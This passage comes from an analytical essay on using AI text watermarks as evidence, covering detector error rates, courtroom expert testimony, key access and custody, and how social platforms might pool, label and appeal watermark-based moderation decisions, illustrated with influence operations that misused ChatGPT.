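The SynthID-Text detector could also report "uncertain", and all 24 of its misses were "uncertain" results. Moving its threshold by 10% would have changed 93.6% of its verdicts. After paraphrasing, 18.6% of its scores went up. One sentence from a standard typing test scored high enough to count as watermarked.

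Tamim and Khan also scored each scheme out of 60 for forensic readiness. The fixed green list got 40, just enough for a conditional pass, although it missed the most texts. They reasonably take this as a warning about scoring systems, including their own. On the Daubert factors, they passed all three schemes on testing and peer review, failed them on error rates and standards, and gave them partial credit for general acceptance.

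#### How far the conclusion holds

The texts were only 50 tokens long, or about 38 words, far short of the 200 tokens above which the EU Code requires marking. Length alone could explain why the detectors missed most of the marked texts they did, even before paraphrasing. The green-list detectors used a threshold of z = 4, so if half the vocabulary is green, a 50-token text needs at least 40 green tokens. If each token had a 76% chance of being green, about 30% of marked 50-token texts would reach that number, compared with more than 99% of 200-token texts reaching their threshold. The model has more choice of words in some texts than in others, so the true rate for 200-token texts would be lower, but still far above 30%.

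A positive result can be reliable even if the detector misses many marked texts. Only about one clean 50-token text in 84,000 would have at least 40 green tokens by chance, so in theory a positive from a detector that finds just 30% of marked texts has a likelihood ratio of about 25,000. The study's data can't confirm a figure that high. None of its 237 human texts tested positive, so the false positive rate could still be as high as 1.6%, which supports a ratio of at least about 19.

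The SynthID-Text result is much worse. Its detection rate was 20% and its false positive rate 5.4%, so a positive is only 3.7 times as likely for watermarked text as for clean text, and no court should rely on that. But the test used the same cut-off for texts of every length, and an average over few tokens varies a lot by chance. At 800 tokens, the random variation would be a quarter as large. If chance caused all ten false positives, fewer than one clean text in a billion would exceed the same cut-off at that length. If the key happened to favour common phrases, longer texts wouldn't solve the problem. The study's results can't distinguish between these explanations, and it tested neither Google's production system nor Anthropic's.

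The paraphrasing results are the most striking, but they come from very few texts. All 100 paraphrases for the first green list came from the same nine detected texts, and the 41 for the second came from five. Even if nine independent texts all lost their watermark, more than a quarter of such texts could still keep it. In the longer texts that Liang and colleagues used, the watermark often survived one paraphrase by Dipper, but much less often one by ChatGPT.

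A negative test on a paraphrase gives a court no reason to doubt a positive test on the original text. Tamim and Khan imagine a defence lawyer who paraphrases the prosecution's text, shows the court that the new version tests negative, and says that the evidence no longer holds. But the paraphrase is a different text, and it would probably test negative whether or not the original was watermarked, so the demonstration has a likelihood ratio of about 1. It does show how easily someone could have removed a watermark from another document, which matters if the prosecution relies on a negative result.

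Two of the study's criticisms still hold. First, detection rates are unstable. Tamim and Khan cite a comparison from Liang and colleagues in which the same scheme, under the same attack, had a detection rate of 86% on one model and 33% on another. The lower rate would cut the likelihood ratio of a positive result by a factor of only 2.6, but such variation makes a negative result very hard to interpret. Second, no standard governs courtroom use. Nobody has set a minimum text length, a detection threshold, a way of testing for false positives or a format for reports, so two experts could handle the same note differently without either breaking a rule.

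### The secret key

Nadia can't repeat the employer's test without Anthropic's help, because only Anthropic has the key. The EU Code gives police free, unlimited access to detectors but doesn't mention courts or defence lawyers. Experts working for a court or the defence might still qualify as verified users with a legitimate need, but they would have to persuade the provider.

The Post Office scandal in Britain shows the danger of evidence that only one side can examine. English courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters, many of them on figures from the Horizon accounting system. The law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the defendants had no way to prove Horizon's faults.

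American courts have disagreed about DNA software. In 2015 a California appeal court allowed the maker of TrueAllele to keep its source code from the defence, while in 2021 a New Jersey one ordered access under a protective order. A watermark key is more sensitive than source code, because anyone who obtained it could forge the mark at will. A court therefore has several options short of handing the key over:

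| Option | What it lets the other side check | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The provider repeats the test | That this text gives this result | The provider vouches for its own product |
| Court-appointed expert | The code, the threshold and the handling of the key | Few people are qualified, and some have worked for providers |
| Blind test set | The error rates on texts like the disputed one | It needs thousands of texts and can't explain one particular result |
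| Supervised access | How the detector treats this text, parts of it and the person's other writing | The provider may see what the other side is investigating |
| Disclosure of the key | Everything | A leak would make forgery and removal much easier |

A blind test is the best starting point because it measures the error rate without revealing the key. An expert could collect 6,000 workplace notes saved before August 2026 and 1,000 that Claude wrote later, add Nadia's note, shuffle them and send them to Anthropic without labels. Anthropic could not favour either side because it would not know which note was in dispute.

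The court could appoint that expert. US judges can do this under Rule 706, and English civil courts can tell both sides to use a single joint expert. In a criminal case, the defence should also have supervised access so that it can test whether the score depends on one repeated heading, or whether the defendant's older writing also scores unusually high. Limiting the number of queries would make it harder to learn the key from the results.

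A provider could also try many keys and report the one that fits. To rule this out, it could deposit a hash of each key with an independent body on the day it starts using the key. *SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) proposes something similar for writers who hide phrases in their documents to find out which models train on them. These writers would seal a record of the phrases in escrow before publishing.

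In an American criminal trial, the prosecution may also have to bring a witness from the provider. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an expert who tells the jury what an absent analyst reported can violate the defendant's right to confront witnesses. Furman notes that lower courts disagree on how broadly to apply this ruling. It may well cover an employee's written explanation of a score, though it may not cover the score itself if software produced it automatically.

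### Custody of the text

The court needs to know that the text the detector tested is the text in the exhibit. Copying a note out of a PDF can add line breaks or join two words, and scanning can change letters. Any such change alters the hash, and some change the tokens the detector sees. The signed result that the EU Code requires on request covers only part of what the court should have:

| Record | What it helps to prevent | Does the Code require it in the signed result? |
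| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash of the submitted text | Someone swapping or editing the text afterwards | Yes |
| Identifier of the detection service | Confusion between providers | Yes |
| Time of the test | Disputes about which result came first | Yes |
| Detector version and the keys tested | A later test on different software passing for a repeat | No |
| Score and threshold | A borderline result passing for a strong one | No |
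| Original file and how someone extracted the text | Errors from copying or scanning | No |
| Every other test of the same text | One side reporting only the best result | No |

The employer should ask for the signed result on the day of the test and keep the text, because the Code requires the provider to delete the submitted text immediately after testing it. The Code also requires detection results to state, where technically feasible, whether they come from a watermark, metadata or some other technique, so that a court can be sure the result didn't come from a style detector.

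A detector may become unavailable before a civil case ends. A provider may retire a detector if its replacement works at least as well and still recognises old marks, but the new detector might give Nadia's note a different score. If a provider closes down without a replacement, the Code requires it to hand the detector only to the market surveillance authorities. The parties should therefore finish any testing they need early in the case.

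### What the expert should say

Suppose the blind test takes place. Of the 1,000 notes by Claude, 750 score 5 or more, and none of the 6,000 older notes does. By the rule of three, the false positive rate at that score could still be 0.05%, so the likelihood ratio is at least about 0.75 / 0.0005, or 1,500. Nadia's note scores 5.66. An expert could then write:

> I considered two propositions. The first is that a Claude model produced or processed most of the wording of this note on or after 2 August 2026. The second is that Nadia typed the note without AI and nobody has changed it since. A score of 5 or more is at least about 1,500 times more probable if the first is true than if the second is. I base this on the attached results of a blind test of 7,000 workplace notes of similar length. The score does not show whether Claude composed the note, translated it or improved its wording. It also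 does not show who used Claude or whether the note describes the meeting accurately. The figure of 1,500 does not allow for someone deliberately imitating the watermark. It is also not the probability that the first proposition is true, which depends on the other evidence in the case.

A faulty statement based on the same test might read:

> The detector is 99.95% accurate, so there is only a 0.05% chance that Nadia wrote this note herself. Claude wrote it after 2 August, and the note is a fabrication.

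The 99.95% figure is not the detector's accuracy, since a quarter of Claude's notes scored below 5. The "0.05% chance" is an example of the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance that a human-written note would score this high with the chance that a note scoring this high was written by a human. "Claude wrote it" does not follow either, because Claude may only have translated or polished a person's text. The jury must decide whether the note is a fabrication, and the expert has not tested anything that would settle that question.

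The jury can combine the first statement with the rest of the case. If the other evidence had left a one in ten chance that Claude processed the note after 2 August, the result would raise it to about 99.4%. Nadia might then say that she wrote the note in June, but had Claude tidy it up in September and forgot to mention it. Her credibility would suffer, because she had sworn that nobody changed it. But the jury could learn little from the watermark about whether the note was a heavily polished June note or a complete fabrication. A copy of the June version in the employer's backups would be much better evidence.

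## Standards for platforms

A social network may receive millions of posts a day, whereas a school tests a few hundred essays on assignments it set itself. Most of the posts are likely to be shorter than 200 tokens, the length above which the EU Code requires a watermark. Many of the network's users have good reasons to use AI, such as translating a post or tidying its grammar. The platform also has more ways to respond than a school does. It can label a post, show it to fewer people, have a person review it, or suspend the account.

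Posting AI text rarely breaks a platform's rules by itself. Suppose 1% of posts are spam, and 80% of spam posts and 20% of honest posts carry a watermark. Even with a perfect detector, a platform that removed every watermarked post would remove about 25 honest posts for every spam post.

When AI-generated text breaks a platform's rules, the breach is usually spam, fraud, impersonation or coordinated deception. American law on fake reviews also targets deception rather than the use of AI. The Federal Trade Commission's rule covers reviews attributed to people who don't exist, including AI-generated ones, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains. A real customer can still have Claude polish an honest review.

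### What platforms do about AI content now

In August 2026, Axios reported that LinkedIn was testing a "seems like AI slop" button, Substack had added Pangram, which detects AI text by its style, and Snap had stopped promoting AI-generated video in its main feed. According to PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products*, YouTube uses signed metadata and SynthID watermarks to add AI labels even when the uploader hasn't disclosed AI use. None of these measures uses a text watermark, and it is unclear whether any large platform checks posts for one.

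Platforms may also have trouble getting a detector. The European Commission's Code doesn't name them among the expert users who must get access, and neither does Anthropic's help page. But the Code's list is not exhaustive, and it includes trusted flaggers, organisations whose reports of illegal content EU platforms must handle first. The Code also encourages providers to make detectors available directly within platforms.

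### Pooling posts

A platform can partly make up for short posts by testing many of them together. Suppose each of the 50 accounts in a network posts one 100-token comment. In the green-list scheme with g at one half, a comment with 55 green tokens has a z-score of 1. About one unmarked comment in six scores at least that high, so the score is almost no evidence against any single account.

Stouffer's method combines the scores:

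pooled z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / √n

If the 50 scores average 1, the pooled score is 50 / √50, or 7.07. Fewer than one in a trillion pools of independent, unmarked comments would score that high. Testing one 5,000-token text with 2,750 green tokens gives the same score. If the comments differ in length, the platform should add up their green tokens and total tokens, so that longer comments count for more.

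Even very short comments may carry some of the mark. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators, probably in China, who often asked ChatGPT for a set number of short comments at once. A response with 50 comments of 40 tokens each is 2,000 tokens long, well above the Code's limit. If the watermark depends on the four preceding tokens, each comment loses the signal in its first four tokens when the operators post it separately. If 60% of the remaining tokens are green, each comment's expected score is about 1.1, and the expected pooled score for all 50 is about 8.

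Pooling also works with a detector that reports only "positive" or "negative", like OpenAI's, if the posts are long enough to test. At a false positive rate of 1%, a pool of 50 independent unwatermarked posts produces five or more positives about once in 7,000 pools.

### How pooling goes wrong

Stouffer's method assumes that the scores are independent. If 50 accounts paste the same comment and it scores 1, the correct pooled score is 1, because the other 49 copies add no evidence. Partial copying also inflates the pooled score. If every pair of scores has a correlation of r, the pooled score must be divided by √(1 + (n − 1)r). For 50 posts that each score 1, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces the pooled score from 7.07 to 2.9 and raises the p-value to about 0.002. Shared hashtags, slogans and quoted headlines can easily produce this much correlation.

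A platform that scores a pool of posts together should score each repeated sequence only once across the pool and compare the result with many pools of older human posts on the same subject. These comparisons would also reveal whether the watermark key favours common phrases, which can badly inflate the score of a large pool.

The choice of accounts can bias the test even more. If an investigator scores 1,000 unmarked posts and pools the 50 highest, those posts average about 2.06 and their pooled score is 14.6, even though none is watermarked. Few investigators would do this deliberately, but adding and dropping accounts until the score looks convincing has much the same effect. The investigator should first decide which accounts belong in the group, using evidence such as shared logins or the timing of posts, and then test posts that were not used in that decision.

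A high pooled score also doesn't show that every account used the model. If 10 accounts score 5 and the other 40 score 0, the average is 1 and the pooled score is again 7.07. Suspending all 50 would punish 40 accounts with no sign of a watermark. Before acting against one account, the platform should pool that account's own posts.

A low score also doesn't rule out that an account took part in an operation. OpenAI linked one group of X accounts to a Chinese operation although none of them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. They had reposted and amplified the operation's accounts, and some accounts from both groups had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. The accounts that quoted it were all created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

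Honest groups can get high pooled scores too. Fifty volunteers who use Claude to translate public health advice might together score well above 7. The result would show that they use a watermarked model, which they may readily admit.

### What identified an Iranian influence operation

In October 2026 OpenAI banned the accounts behind an Iranian campaign it calls "Bogus Bylines" (*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*). The operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They used ChatGPT to improve the articles, write pitches to editors, draft internal reports and produce batches of social media comments.

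Most of the evidence OpenAI has described came from its own service. The accounts appeared to originate in Iran, and their users wrote mainly in Persian and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. A social network can see its own users' logins but not what they type into ChatGPT, so it would have needed OpenAI's help to get most of this evidence.

One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Staff don't review those posts before publication, but the site's rules prohibit "Pretending to be someone you're not." The persona broke that rule whether or not ChatGPT helped write the text.

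A watermark test would have added very little, because nearly all of the articles would have tested negative. They date from July 2025 to October 2026, and OpenAI didn't begin introducing its watermark in ChatGPT until October 2026, and then only in the EU.

Even if every article had carried a watermark, the watermarks would have been weak evidence of a false identity. If ChatGPT had polished 95% of the articles by invented journalists and 40% of those by genuine foreign contributors, a correct detection would have a likelihood ratio of 2.4, which would raise the probability of a false identity from 1% to 2.3%. Further articles under the same name would add little, because an honest writer who has ChatGPT polish one article probably does so with most of them. The watermark would have been more useful afterwards, when an outlet wanted to check OpenAI's claim that its model had worked on the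 articles.

The Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed at the same time would have been even harder to find this way. It ran a fake research centre in Latin America, and Antoniuk reports that much of the centre's published material appeared to be original work by local employees who didn't know who they were working for. NPR adds that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, which no platform would have been able to test.

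OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an earlier case in which ChatGPT wrote social media posts promoting a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. A watermark could have helped identify those posts, but not the articles they linked to. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked were copies of work published elsewhere. According to Brandt's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the institute also listed at least three current or former Council on Foreign Relations experts who had never heard of it. Searching for the original articles and contacting the listed experts gave much better evidence of deception than a watermark could have.

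### Who has to label published text

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires deployers, meaning people or organisations that use an AI system, to label AI text they publish on matters of public interest. The definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, as the news-technology body IPTC notes. The duty therefore applies to a news site or a company, but not to someone who posts about politics as a hobby. A platform has this duty for text it publishes using AI itself, such as a news summary, but not for its users' posts.

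The term "public interest" is fairly broad here. Barnes & Thornburg's list of topics includes politics, public services, justice, health, the environment, consumer safety, and economic or scientific developments open to public debate.

The exception covers text that is under human review or editorial control and for which someone has editorial responsibility. A grammar check alone isn't enough. According to Barnes & Thornburg, the publisher should be able to point to evidence of a real review. Under the European Commission's Code, however, signatories without existing editorial procedures must name whoever is responsible and describe how they review text, but they needn't document the review of each article. The lack of a review record for one unlabelled news article therefore doesn't show a breach.

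Readers can't see the provider's watermark, so it doesn't replace the deployer's label. The Code offers one icon for AI-generated material and another for AI-modified material. A platform can't determine from a watermark which icon to use, so the publisher has to supply that information. The Code encourages platforms that sign it to let publishers do this in their upload forms.

### Reasons and appeals

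Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) normally requires a platform to give a user specific reasons when it removes or demotes their post, or suspends their account, for illegal content or a breach of its terms. The reasons must include the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, any use of automated tools, and how to challenge the decision. The Act's list of restrictions that trigger this duty doesn't include labels that don't reduce a post's visibility. The duty also doesn't cover deceptive, high-volume commercial content, such as ordinary spam, but that exception usually wouldn't apply to a political campaign.

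A statement of reasons is better if it names the rule and the breach. For example, a platform could write, "You posted as a journalist who does not exist, which our rules on impersonation forbid. An automated test also found an OpenAI watermark in your articles." "Our systems detected AI" would be a poor statement because it names neither.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform can't make them by automated means alone, so running the watermark detector again would not be enough. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body under Article 21, though its decision isn't binding. Small companies are generally exempt from both articles.

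### A graded standard

Platforms should require stronger evidence to suspend a user than to open a review, because a mistaken suspension can deprive the user of their audience or income, while a mistaken review takes some staff time. The numbers below are proposals.

| Response | Watermark result | Other evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review by a person | A score that at most one in 10,000 comparable human posts or pools would reach | None |
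| Label | A score that at most one in 100,000 human posts would reach, on a text of at least 400 tokens | None, if the platform has a published labelling rule |
| Reduced distribution | The result required for a label, or one equally strong for the account's own posts pooled together | Signs of spam or deception by that account |
| Suspension | None required | Enough evidence about that account to justify suspension without the watermark |

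The label on watermarked text should read "An AI model may have processed this text", because the watermark doesn't support a stronger claim. Platforms should preferably keep the label for news and similar material, where readers have the most reason to want it. Labeling every post would mainly expose people who use AI to write in a second language.

The false positive limit for labels is strict because platforms test so many posts. If a platform tests eight million unwatermarked posts a day, a false positive rate of 0.1% produces 8,000 wrong labels daily, while a rate of one in 100,000 produces 80. Supporting the lower rate takes roughly 300,000 unwatermarked posts, which a large platform can find more easily than a school can by using posts that predate watermarking.

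A platform may be unable to review every account before suspending a large network. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports that X found 200,000 bot accounts in one investigation. In such a case, reviewers could check how the investigators defined the network and then examine a random sample of accounts. The platform would still need to offer each account an appeal, because even if reviewers found no genuine users among 300 sampled accounts, up to 1% of the network, or 2,000 accounts, could still belong to genuine users.

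Showing a campaign's posts to fewer people for a few days is a reasonable compromise when the campaign is spreading quickly and the evidence is incomplete. The platform should lift the restriction automatically if reviewers don't confirm the deception by a set date.

#### Error figures to publish

The DSA already requires most platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. For text watermarks, a useful report would give:

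- the false positive rate on human posts, by length and language, with the number of posts tested
- the false positive rate for pools of human posts, including pools with shared hashtags and quotations
- the providers whose watermarks the platform tests for
- the number of labels, restrictions and suspensions that relied partly on a watermark
- the share of those decisions that reviewers found to be wrong in a random audit.

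Platforms need the audit because appeals alone can't measure the error rate. Suppose a platform suspends 10,000 accounts, 400 users appeal and 100 succeed. The platform could report that it was wrong in 25% of appeals or in 1% of suspensions, but many wrongly suspended users may never have appealed. If reviewers audit 500 randomly chosen suspensions and find 20 mistakes, the error rate is about 4%, with a plausible range of roughly 2.5% to 6%. That would mean about 400 wrongful suspensions, including about 300 that appeals had not corrected.
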